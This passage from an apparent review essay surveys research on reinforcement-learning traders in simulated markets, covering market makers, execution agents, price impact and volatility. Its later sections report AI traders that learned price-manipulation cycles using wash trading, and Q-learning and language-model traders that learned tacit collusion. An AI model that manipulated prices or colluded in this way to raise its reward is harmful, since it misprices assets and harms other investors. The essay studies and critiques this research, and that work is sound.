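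The reward has so many parts that its effect is hard to trace. Win rate had the largest weight among the short-term measures, yet the learner's win rate was only 27 per cent. The day traders had a win rate of 59 per cent but gained only 5.5 per cent, so a high win rate was a poor guide to profit.

The learner's returns seemed to depend on the mix of other traders. In shorter trials, it lost 6.1 per cent on average with one trader of each rule-following type and gained 8.0 per cent with ten of each. Zou and Siebers attribute the improvement to the variety of behaviour the learner could observe, although the number of traders also changed.

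*StockMARL* states that its traders' actions shape price trends and liquidity, but every order trades at the day's recorded opening price. The simulation therefore tests whether watching others helps a trader, but it can't test whether the learner makes the market more or less stable.

### Market makers that learn

In an early study, Maeda, DeGraw, Kitano and colleagues (2020) trained a deep reinforcement learner in a simulated order book where its trades affected the price. With a reward designed for the task, the learner found a strategy with a good balance of return and risk. Other researchers studied market makers, who supply liquidity.

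In *Deep Q-Learning Market Makers in a Multi-Agent Simulated Stock Market*, Fernández Vicente, Fernández Rebollo and García Polo (2021) simulated two-hour trading sessions with 100 noise traders, 10 fundamentalists, 10 trend followers and a rule-based market maker. These agents produced a reference spread. The learning market makers then competed for the orders of 50 further investors, who bought and sold at random but always chose the cheapest quote.

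Each learner used DQN to choose its bid and ask prices and how many of its shares to sell off. Its reward was its income from the spread, plus any gain or minus any loss in the value of its shares, minus the cost of selling shares off.

A single learner earned about $159,000 per session, averaged over 250 sessions that included its training, while two rivals that set their quotes at random lost money. When three learners competed, one earned $129,000 and the others lost $5,000 and $45,000, so together they made about half as much as the single learner. The single learner's quotes ended up about 20 per cent closer to the market price than the reference spread, and one of the three competitors' quotes were about 40 per cent closer. Competition therefore made trading cheaper for some investors. However, the competitor that lost the most had moved its selling price further from the market price.

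Fernández Vicente and colleagues also froze two trained policies and put them in a market with a new learner. The frozen policies earned $780,000 and $165,000 per session on average, and the learner earned $121,000. But the first frozen policy's results had a standard deviation of $1.4 million, about ten times the learner's, and its worst loss was $8.2 million. They conclude that market makers should keep adapting, even though the frozen policies earned more on average. They didn't measure volatility, but large losses can affect price stability, because a real firm that lost $8.2 million in two hours might stop quoting.

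The doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Fernández Vicente's *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adds a penalty for large inventories to the reward. It trains market makers against 0, 1, 5 and 7 learning competitors, then combines the resulting policies, giving more weight to those that have done well recently. The thesis assesses the market maker's rewards, wealth and inventory, but inventory control could also help the wider market, since a market maker that has to sell a large holding in a hurry takes liquidity instead of supplying it.

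### Customers that learn

In *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator*, Ardon, Vadori and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train both market makers and their customers. Customers who always choose the cheapest quote are easy for a market maker to deal with, so the simulation let them learn as well. The three market makers shared one neural network, and the customers, a group of liquidity takers, shared another. Both groups could also trade on an exchange, represented by a statistical model of an order book that reacts to trades.

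In outline, both groups had the same kind of reward:

reward = weight × (profit − penalty for risk) − (1 − weight) × distance from target

Each market maker has a target market share, and each taker has targets for how often to buy and sell. A taker with a profit weight of 0 trades to meet its targets whatever the price, while one with a weight of 1 trades only for profit.

The researchers started with 12 takers that traded to meet targets, then added 2, 4, 8 or 12 that sought profit. As the number of profit-seekers rose, the market makers offered worse prices. Profit-seekers trade only when the price suits them, so market makers often lose on these trades and have to charge everyone more to compensate. With many profit-seekers, quotes became so poor that those traders almost stopped trading. Market makers also offered worse prices when they had less contact with the takers that had to meet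 targets.

Ardon and colleagues published these results as graphs without averages, and they measured quotes, not price fluctuations. The experiment still shows how learning can reduce liquidity when each trader only pursues its own profit, without any herding or copying.

### Market orders and limit orders

The effect on volatility is clearer in Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie (2023), *Many learning agents interacting with an agent-based market model*. The researchers started with chartists, fundamentalists and fast market makers that followed fixed rules. They then added execution agents, which must buy or sell a large quantity within the day and split it into smaller orders. These agents learn to get better prices than the rest of the market, and receive a penalty that grows the longer the order is unfinished.

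Dicks and Gebbie (2022) trained a single agent with tabular Q-learning in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*. A later study uses the same small set of states, and its agents don't use neural networks either. It still belongs in this comparison because its agents trade within the day in a continuous order book.

The table shows the standard deviation of price changes, in hundredths of a per cent:

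| Market | Standard deviation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a learning buyer and a learning seller, market orders only | 4.60 | 3.90 to 5.30 |
| With a seller that splits its order evenly and doesn't learn | 4.04 | 3.36 to 4.75 |
| Without execution agents | 2.31 | 1.61 to 3.02 |
| With a learning buyer that can also use limit orders | 1.48 | 0.78 to 2.18 |
| Real shares in Naspers, Johannesburg, one day in 2019 | 1.39 | 1.19 to 1.59 |

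Most of the increase in volatility probably comes from adding large market orders, which use up offers in the book. The learners in the first row seem to double volatility, but a seller that didn't learn raised it almost as much. An agent that can leave limit orders for others supplies some liquidity itself, and its market was the calmest of those simulated.

The size of that calming effect is uncertain. Its confidence interval overlaps the one for the market without execution agents, and the table has no result for a single learning buyer restricted to market orders, which would allow a direct comparison. But price impact was also lower in the markets whose agents could use limit orders. The researchers found no conclusive evidence that learning itself reduced price impact.

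Their account of extreme price moves is less reliable. They write that a balanced pair of learners may reduce these moves, but their results suggest that extreme moves were more common with the pair. The tail index, which falls as extreme moves become more common, was 0.83 with the pair and 1.39 with the seller that didn't learn.

### When every trader learns

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, built a market made up entirely of learners. It has 4 market makers and 10 takers, each with its own neural network trained by PPO, and no recorded prices or rule-following traders to steer the market. Dicks and colleagues speculate that such a market wouldn't work because the learners would find too little liquidity.

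The rewards help to explain why it works, because they build in a supply of liquidity and a rough balance between buyers and sellers. They have the same form as those of Ardon and colleagues, with equal weights on profit and the target. Three of the market makers each aim to supply half of the market's liquidity, and the fourth aims to supply all of it. These targets can't all be met, so the market makers always have a reason to offer more. Some takers aim to buy more often than they sell and others the reverse, but the targets nearly cancel out across all ten takers.

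Yao and colleagues trained the agents for ten hours of trading, then ran the market for another ten hours in three versions. In one the agents kept learning, in another their policies stayed frozen, and in the third the agents had never trained. The table gives the average excess kurtosis of returns over ten simulations, with real prices of Google, Apple and Amazon shares from one day in 2012 and a market of random traders for comparison:

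| Market | 1 second | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 92.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Agents that keep learning | 10.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Frozen agents | 142.7 | 117.9 | 98.1 | 54.0 |
| Untrained agents | 74.3 | 38.1 | 26.7 | 16.9 |
| Random traders | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Extreme price moves were far more common with frozen agents, which stopped learning after training, than with agents that kept learning. They were also more common with frozen agents than with untrained ones. This may be because a frozen agent can't adjust when the market drifts into conditions it didn't meet in training.

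This result need not contradict SYMBA, where faster learning brought more crashes, because Yao and colleagues compared learning with no learning, while SYMBA's experiments compared slower learning with faster. A market could be calmest when its traders learn fast enough to keep up with one another but not so fast that they all react to the latest price change. PPO's limit on each update and the market makers might also prevent the sudden shifts that SYMBA's agents make. Yao and colleagues would have to vary the learning rate in their own market to separate these explanations.

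### How the learners respond to a shock

Yao and colleagues then added an agent that went through 88 cycles of selling 30,000 shares a second for five seconds and then waiting 400 seconds. With untrained agents, the price fell sharply and stayed down. It returned to its earlier level with agents whose learning was frozen, and recovered only partly with agents that kept learning.

When the order book was lopsided, the market makers that kept learning moved their bids and asks further apart and shifted both downwards, while the frozen ones did so less. In a second test, the researchers changed the takers' targets during the run so that most wanted first to sell and then to buy. The market makers again learned to widen the gap between their bids and asks and to move both in the direction of the price.

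The researchers consider the partial recovery the most realistic result, because large sales in real markets usually have a lasting effect on the price. But a lasting fall makes sense in a real market partly because the seller may know something about the company. The simulation has no company to know about, and its market makers have instead learned from repeated sales to expect more selling. The price recovered more fully with the frozen agents, which makes their market more resilient by the usual measure, although it had more extreme moves in normal trading.

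### What happens when takers seek only profit

An appendix to the same study gives the most direct evidence on how rewards affect market quality. Yao and colleagues removed the targets from some agents' rewards and measured the spread and the standard deviation of the price:

| Agents rewarded only for profit | Average spread | Standard deviation of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Takers | 0.147 ± 0.129 | 21.19 ± 21.12 |
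| Market makers | 0.025 ± 0.004 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| Both | 0.024 ± 0.004 | 0.19 ± 0.17 |

When only the takers sought pure profit, the price fluctuated about 260 times as much as when only the market makers sought it, and the spread was about six times as wide. Without targets, nothing keeps the takers' buying and selling in balance, so they can all trade in the same direction. The variation between runs was as large as the average, which suggests that some runs became very unstable while others stayed fairly calm.

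It is harder to explain why the market stayed calm when both groups sought only profit. Perhaps market makers without a market-share target could protect themselves from takers that exploited them, while those with the target kept supplying liquidity. The researchers offer no explanation and don't give the number of runs or a comparable row for the standard rewards. The description of a fourth experiment, in which the market makers were supposed to focus on market share, contains an error, because the listed weight would switch that target off.

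### One network for everyone

Yao and colleagues gave each agent its own network because sharing one made the agents' behaviour "quite correlated", even though they had different rewards. The traders in *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* share one network but still take on different roles. Removing the differences in these traders' preferences made their roles less distinct and significantly reduced their total utility, the model's measure of their satisfaction.

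Different preferences can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the 2024 study also differed, and their networks received those differences as inputs. Timing may also matter. In the shared-network market, one randomly chosen trader acts at a time, and the next sees the result. Agents in the 2024 market act in parallel, so similar decisions can reach the order book together.

The shared-network market also differs in its reward, which penalises every trader when the order book is thin or lopsided, and adds a penalty that grows the longer the price stays on one side of fundamental value. These penalties make a liquid, fairly priced market part of each trader's goal and discourage traders from all buying or selling at once, although the researchers argue that a reward specifies what to optimise and not how to act. Real traders aren't penalised for every imbalance in the market, so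 a shared network that produces varied behaviour under this reward might lead all traders to buy or sell at once without it.

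## Learning agents large enough to move the price

SYMBA's agents are small, and each learns as though its orders don't affect the price. That assumption fails for a trader that owns a large part of the market. Such a trader can learn to profit from its effect on the price, and a few of them can learn to trade less aggressively together.

### Very large orders in SYMBA

To study the effect of size, Lussange and Gutkin chose one of SYMBA's 500 agents at random each trading year and gave it enough shares or cash to place a very large order. After the agent sent the order, they reset its portfolio to its former value. They sorted the orders into three groups (up to 5 per cent, 5 to 10 per cent and 10 to 15 per cent of all shares) and ran the market 150 times. An average agent starts with about 80 shares, so the largest orders equalled the holdings of 50 to 75 agents.

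For each order, they compared volatility over equal periods before and after it. Volatility rose after orders of every size. The rise was larger over longer periods and grew faster than order size. They plot these results without giving numbers, and suggest that volatility rises exponentially with order size and that very large orders may change a market irreversibly. Three groups of orders are too few to identify an exponential curve, and comparing two periods can't show that a change is permanent.

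The experiment also adds wealth to the market. When the chosen agent buys with cash that the modellers supplied, the sellers keep that cash after the reset. When it sells, the buyers keep the extra shares, whereas a real fund that sells a large holding adds no shares to the market. Lussange and Gutkin think this extra wealth explains why the effect is stronger over long periods, because the other agents go on trading with it. If so, part of the rise in volatility comes from the added wealth and not from the size of the order.

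The volatility measure may also contribute. The standard deviation of the price includes slow drifts as well as sudden moves. If an order pushes the price from £100 to £110 and the price drifts back over six months, a one-week window contains almost none of the drift and a six-month window contains all of it.

The experiment shows how a large order affects a market but not what a large trader would learn, because a different agent sends the order each year and then loses the extra wealth.

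### How far an order moves the price

Price impact is the change in price that an order causes, as a function of its size. In SYMBA it results from the offers in the book, but many models use a formula instead. The simplest is linear:

price change = λ × (order ÷ daily volume)

The square-root version is:

price change = λ × √(order ÷ daily volume)

The price change is a fraction of the price, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The table uses λ = 0.008, the value Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) chose for their simulation in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*.

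| Order as a share of daily volume | Linear impact | Square-root impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 400% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Under the square-root formula, small orders move the price more than their size suggests and very large ones move it less.

A small trader only needs to predict the price, but a large trader also has to allow for how its own orders change the price. This usually makes it trade less, since each share it buys raises the cost of the next one. But it may also learn that it can raise the price and then sell.

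SYMBA's learning rule would mislead a trader of this size. An agent that bought 15 per cent of all shares would cause much of the price rise that followed, but the hindsight correction would treat the rise as a sign that it had predicted well.

### Learned cycles of buying and selling

Zhou and colleagues put one large trader in a market with 20,000 retail traders (private individuals who trade for themselves). The retail traders do not learn; 70 per cent become more likely to buy as the price rises over five days, and the rest trade at random. The price follows the square-root formula and also moves 1 per cent of the way towards a fixed fundamental value each day.

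The large trader has enough capital to buy a quarter of the shares available for trading. A small neural network sets how much the trader buys and sells each day. Zhou and colleagues trained the network by evolutionary search, a form of direct policy search. They simulated 40 versions of the network, scored each by its portfolio's return, created new versions resembling the best ones, and repeated this for 800 generations. Each version gets one score for an entire run, whereas a SYMBA agent gets a reward for each trade.

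The trained trader repeatedly bought shares, pushed the price up and sold. It completed 8 to 11 of these cycles in 2,000 trading days, or about eight years. Its return averaged 37.7 per cent across 20 runs, or about 4 per cent a year, and was positive in every run. To push the price up, it bought and sold at the same time, a practice called wash trading, which real markets prohibit. The trader didn't need wash trading to profit. When the modellers switched off the effect of wash trading on the price, it earned 39.7 per cent, against 36.7 per cent in matching runs with the effect left on. Simple rules such as buying after a rise earned almost nothing or lost money.

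The modellers may have steered the training towards cycles. Their main text gives the final return as the score, but an appendix compares the trader with one trained without a "cycle bonus", so at least one version must have been rewarded for completing cycles. The version without the bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles, so the bonus can't be the cause.

It is less clear whether the cycles continue indefinitely. In the same comparison, the trader earned 43.2 per cent over 4,000 days, hardly more than the 39.0 per cent it earned over 2,000. The text reports 16 to 20 cycles for the longer runs, but the accompanying table lists 10. If the table is right, the cycles almost stopped after the 2,000 days for which the trader had trained. This is plausible because the day number is one of its inputs.

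### Why the cycles sustain themselves

Zhou and colleagues explain the cycles with two simplified equations, one for the gap between price and fundamental value and one for the trader's holding. The trader's response to price changes pushes the price further from fundamental value. The pull towards fundamental value and the trader's tendency to return to a target holding bring it back. Like a child on a swing, the price keeps cycling only if the pushes make up for friction.

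The swings die out unless the trader's capital exceeds about 1.3 per cent of the value of the shares available for trading (1.57 per cent according to an approximate formula), because with less capital its pushes are too weak to sustain them. The trader in the main simulation had about 19 times the threshold amount. Just above the threshold the swings are small, and they grow roughly with the square root of the capital above it, so quadrupling that excess roughly doubles the swings.

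Manipulation can be profitable below the threshold. Traders that trained with capital of only 1 per cent made a profit, because a trader can gain from a few temporary price rises without keeping a cycle going. Among the levels tested from 1 to 10 per cent, returns were highest at 2 per cent, because larger traders' own price impact costs them more.

The cycles also persist without herding. When Zhou and colleagues removed the retail traders' demand from the equations, the swings shrank only from 2.27 to 2.17 per cent of the price. The large trader responds to its holding and to a price that its orders have moved, and this loop is enough to sustain the cycles. The result depends on the calibration, in which the large trader's orders outweigh the retail traders' by about 140 to 1. With herding demand ten times as strong, the swings grew and then, beyond a certain point, disappeared abruptly.

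Replacing square-root impact with linear impact, with the same λ, removes the self-sustaining cycles from the equations at any level of capital. The trader's orders are small near the balance point, and small orders hardly move the price under the linear formula. For an order of 1 per cent of daily volume, a slight change in order size moves the price five times as much under the square-root formula as under the linear one.

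The word "necessary" in the paper's title is stronger than this test justifies. A linear formula with a larger λ would also respond strongly to small orders, and might sustain cycles too. The modellers made the comparison in the simplified equations and don't report training a trader under linear impact in the full simulation. They also contradict themselves about a market with only retail traders. In the abstract they say linear impact makes it stable, but in the results section they say linear impact makes it unstable when herding is moderately strong.

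Evidence from real markets also fits this explanation poorly. Zhou and colleagues cite research finding that price impact is linear for small orders and follows the square root of order size only for large ones. The cycles depend on the square-root curve being steep near zero, where the real curve seems to be straight. The modellers partly allow for this by assuming a minimum level of random trading, which limits the steepness.

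### When a learner finds profitable manipulation

Curved impact can make it profitable to buy and then sell the same number of shares, even without information about the company. If price changes are permanent, the table above implies that 100 purchases of 1 per cent of daily volume raise the price by about 8 per cent, while selling all those shares at once lowers it by 0.8 per cent. With linear impact, both change the price by 0.8 per cent and the gain disappears. Huberman and Stanzl formalised this kind of manipulation in 2004. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) examines whether a learner can find such a strategy from limited data.

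In one experiment, a simulated trader has 21 steps and must begin and end with no shares, so it can profit only from its own effect on the price. Its trading costs rise with the speed of trading. The learner is an actor-critic neural network that observes the time, its holding and the price, and trains for 500 rounds. The researchers compare it with a program that is given the correct equations but has to estimate their coefficients from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before it calculates a strategy. They test each strategy in 1,000 new rounds.

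| Volatility | Learner, 500 rounds | Program, 500 orders | Program, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | No reliable gain | Loss | Loss |
| Intermediate | Small, reliable gain | Loss | About zero |
| Low | Small, reliable gain | Loss | Larger gain on average |

When data are scarce, the learner does better than the program because it doesn't have to estimate the coefficients, and small errors in those estimates lead to bad strategies. At low volatility, 5,000 orders are enough for good estimates, and the program does better. At intermediate volatility, only 5 per cent of the program's 100 repetitions were significant, which is about what chance alone would produce, although Tsaknaki and colleagues credit it with a significant gain there too.

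At high volatility, even a program with the exact coefficients made no reliable gain. The learner's average gain was about a fortieth of the typical variation between rounds, so it would take roughly 6,200 rounds to show that the gain was unlikely to be luck.

High volatility is also the most realistic case. Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft shares in April 2018, and the other two levels are about six and eight times lower. Their impact formula favours manipulation because it raises the order size to the power 0.1, which curves much more sharply than a square root (a power of 0.5). The closer the power is to 1, the smaller the position a manipulator should take.

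The learner's reward also has a problem, because the published formula adds the value of each purchase even though a purchase costs money. The researchers link the learner's buying first to this formula, and report that reversing the sign makes it sell first. An agent that is rewarded for buying and must sell everything at the last step would follow the profitable pattern without having learned that it is profitable. The learner did adjust the size of its trades, which became less aggressive during training. Still, unless the program differs from the published formula, the profits are weaker evidence that the learner discovered manipulation than they appear to be.

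Tsaknaki and colleagues argue that a reinforcement learner may exploit existing opportunities for manipulation, since its reward doesn't distinguish manipulation from other ways of making money. They don't argue that reinforcement learning creates these opportunities. They suggest that future trading programs should include explicit constraints against manipulation.

### Traders that hold back together

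A trader can also profit by trading less, if its competitors do the same. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several traders who know what an asset is worth. They trade alongside a market maker, who sets the price, and noise traders, ordinary investors who respond to the price but have no information about value. The model extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model. The informed traders want to buy when the asset is worth more than its price, but their buying raises the price and reduces their profit.

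Suppose that two traders know a share is worth £101, and that the price would be £100 without their orders. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by 47p. The proportions in this example come from Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, who use a simpler version of the same market:

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 71 each | £100.67 | £23.57 each |
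| Both hold back | 53 each | £100.50 | £26.52 each |
| One cheats | 80 and 53 | £100.62 | £29.83 for the cheat, £19.89 for the other |

Each trader earns an eighth more when both hold back than when they compete, but either could earn still more by cheating. Members of a cartel keep to the arrangement because the others would punish cheating.

Dou and colleagues let Q-learning traders play this game without any way to communicate. Each observed only the previous period's value and price. They learned to earn profits above the competitive level in two ways, depending on the market.

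The first way to collude requires few noise traders and a price that doesn't closely follow value. The traders hold back while the price stays near its usual level. If it moves far from that level, they all trade aggressively for a while, which reduces everyone's profit. This threat deters cheating. The strategy resembles the "price-trigger" strategy that economists had already described for human cartels. Dou and colleagues proved that perfectly rational traders could also sustain it, but only under the same conditions, because traders must be able to detect cheating from the price, and their own orders must not move the price so much that their advantage vanishes.

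In noisier or more efficient markets, the traders don't learn to punish, but they still hold back because of a bias in how they learn. Large orders have more variable profits, so a bad run of noise trades is more likely to put an agent off an aggressive strategy than a cautious one. This is the same hot stove effect that made the Q-learning investors in the ECB paper withdraw their money. Dou and colleagues call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through biased learning "artificial stupidity".

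Less noise makes the price-trigger kind more profitable but weakens the learning bias. Making traders more patient strengthens the price-trigger kind but barely affects the bias. A higher learning rate increases the profits that come from the bias, because traders give recent bad luck more weight and all become more cautious. In SYMBA, faster learning led to crashes instead.

The informed traders' extra profits come mainly from the ordinary investors under the price-trigger strategy, but mainly from the noise traders under the learning bias.

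### Is anyone enforcing it?

High profits alone don't show whether traders would punish cheating. To test this, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared the rival's later orders with those in the original. Both markets used the same random draws, so any difference came from the deviation.

Q-learning traders closed 86 per cent of the gap between competitive trading and the cartel level, but when one deviated, its rivals didn't react at all. The deviating trader gained 23 per cent of one period's competitive profit. Traders that cared only about the current period, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, held back even more than a cartel would. The collusive behaviour disappeared when the researchers also updated the estimates for actions the traders hadn't taken, much as SYMBA's hindsight correction does. This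 suggests that a learning bias caused the collusion.

With much less noise, the rivals did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This doesn't refute the price-trigger result, because Dou and colleagues' theory also requires prices that are slow to reflect value. The market that Tran and Yu describe has no ordinary investors to cause that delay, so by that theory it shouldn't support price-trigger collusion.

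Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. One model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself and learned to set its order equal to the value in its prompt. In a market with a lot of noise trading, this looked like collusion, with profits 1.15 times the competitive level. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, and it did not respond to deviations. In a market with half as much noise, a separate run learned the same habit, which made it trade more aggressively than competitors would.

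Language-model traders that received only a prompt didn't punish rivals unless the researchers told them to. None of 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders showed a significant response. The method did detect punishment by traders told to punish, so a flaw in the test probably doesn't explain the lack of response. Tran and Yu acknowledge that the method could miss strategies that punish only repeated cheating.

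Programs that set the prices of goods are more likely than trading programs to punish rivals. In Tran and Yu's tests, Q-learning sellers responded to a price cut with an even larger one, and the seller that cut first lost money. GPT-5.2 was the only prompted language model that punished price cuts without being told to. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) found that in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, a forced price cut led the rival to cut its price too, and nearly all pairs later returned to their earlier prices. Yet in 1,023 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more with a different strategy. This finding and Tran and Yu's can both be true if a single price cut loses money but a better long-run strategy exists that neither seller has found.

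Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. The distinction matters because competition law mainly targets agreements. If traders enforce a cartel through punishment, regulators could try to disrupt that punishment. A better learning rule would remove the problem if the traders instead hold back because of a learning bias.

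### Less accurate prices can be calmer

Dou and colleagues find that collusion makes prices less informative, increases mispricing and reduces liquidity. These are separate kinds of harm, and none of them requires higher volatility. Tran and Yu's formulas for two informed traders, with a market maker who adjusts to their behaviour, give the following results:

| | Competing | Holding back |
|---|---|---|
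| Share of a change in value that reaches the price | 67% | 50% |
| Price change caused by 100 shares | 47p | 50p |
| Standard deviation of the price, if that of value is 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

When the traders hold back, the price is less accurate and each order moves it slightly more. The price also fluctuates about 13 per cent less, so a regulator that monitored only volatility would think the market had improved.

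### Overpricing that suits both sides

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of mispricing, in which the price keeps rising above fundamental value. The model has one market maker, representing everyone who supplies liquidity, and one taker, representing everyone who places orders. The maker decides how strongly orders move the price, using a square-root formula, and the taker decides how much to trade. Neither can borrow or sell short. The fundamental price is what the same random news would have produced if trading did not move the price.

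Both traders value their shares at the current market price. Suppose each holds 100 shares when the price is £100, and the taker buys one share from the maker at £101, which becomes the new price. The taker now has 101 shares and £101 less cash, so its wealth has risen by £100. The maker has 99 shares and £101 more cash, so its wealth has also risen by £100. Together they are £200 richer on paper, although their combined shares and cash are unchanged.

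Foscari and colleagues prove that many kinds of learner will drift towards this outcome, including learners that care about long-run wealth. In their simulations, purchases came to move the price a lot while trading volume fell. Sell orders stopped moving the price, and their volume went to zero. The price therefore rises on very little trading, leaving the asset mispriced and the market less liquid for buyers. A similar incentive may have contributed to the long overvaluations in Rutkauskas and Ramanauskas's market, where rewards also rose with the price.

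The result depends on the traders jointly owning an asset. In a prediction market, every bet that an event will happen has a matching bet that it won't, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and the model predicts no persistent overpricing. Researchers could test this by comparing prediction markets with stock markets. Foscari and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and don't expect real prices to rise without limit.

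SYMBA's agents have less reason to behave this way. Their trading reward depends on the shares in a particular order, so a rise in the value of shares they already own earns them nothing extra.

### From a few learners to many

Enforced collusion should become harder as the number of traders grows. In Tran and Yu's market, a trader that cheats on a two-member cartel earns 12.5 per cent more than its usual cartel profit in that period. By the same formulas, cheating on a ten-member cartel earns a trader about three times its usual profit. For the cartel to hold, ten traders must value next period's profit at 75 per cent or more of today's, compared with 53 per cent for two traders. Cheating is also hard to detect, because in the two-member cartel it typically changes the total order flow by only a quarter of the flow's normal random variation. Dou and colleagues also find that collusion weakens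 as the number of informed traders rises.

The learning bias doesn't depend on detection, so it could survive in a larger market if most traders use similar algorithms. A trader with a better algorithm would profit by trading more aggressively, which would push the price closer to value. Dou and colleagues doubt that anyone would adopt one, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would fall. But that argument assumes each firm would give up an immediate gain for fear of how the others would respond. Tran and Yu's traders didn't need to show that restraint. A firm that could profit from a better algorithm before its rivals caught up would have good reason to use it.

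Overpricing is also harder to sustain in a large market. In Foscari and colleagues' model, pushing up the price costs nothing because the new price lasts. If half of each rise faded by the next day, a purchase would be profitable only for a trader that already held more shares than it had to buy. A dominant holder can easily meet that condition, but a small trader can't, because the order needed to move the price would be many times larger than its holding.

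Zhou and colleagues' manipulation results come from a model that they say lacks adaptive retail traders, competing institutions and a full order book. The retail traders respond to price rises in the same way after the ninth cycle as after the first, and no other large trader sells early to take the profit. A formula sets the price, so the simulation doesn't test whether an order book would contain enough buyers at the raised price.

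SYMBA, by contrast, has hundreds of learners but no large trader that learns to use its size. A useful experiment would combine the two by giving one SYMBA agent a permanent 15 per cent of the shares, letting it split its orders, and having it learn alongside the other 499. If the fundamentalists learned to sell whenever the large agent pushed the price up, its profits should shrink. If the trend followers traded in the same direction as the large agent, its price cycles could become larger than in a market where no other agent learns.
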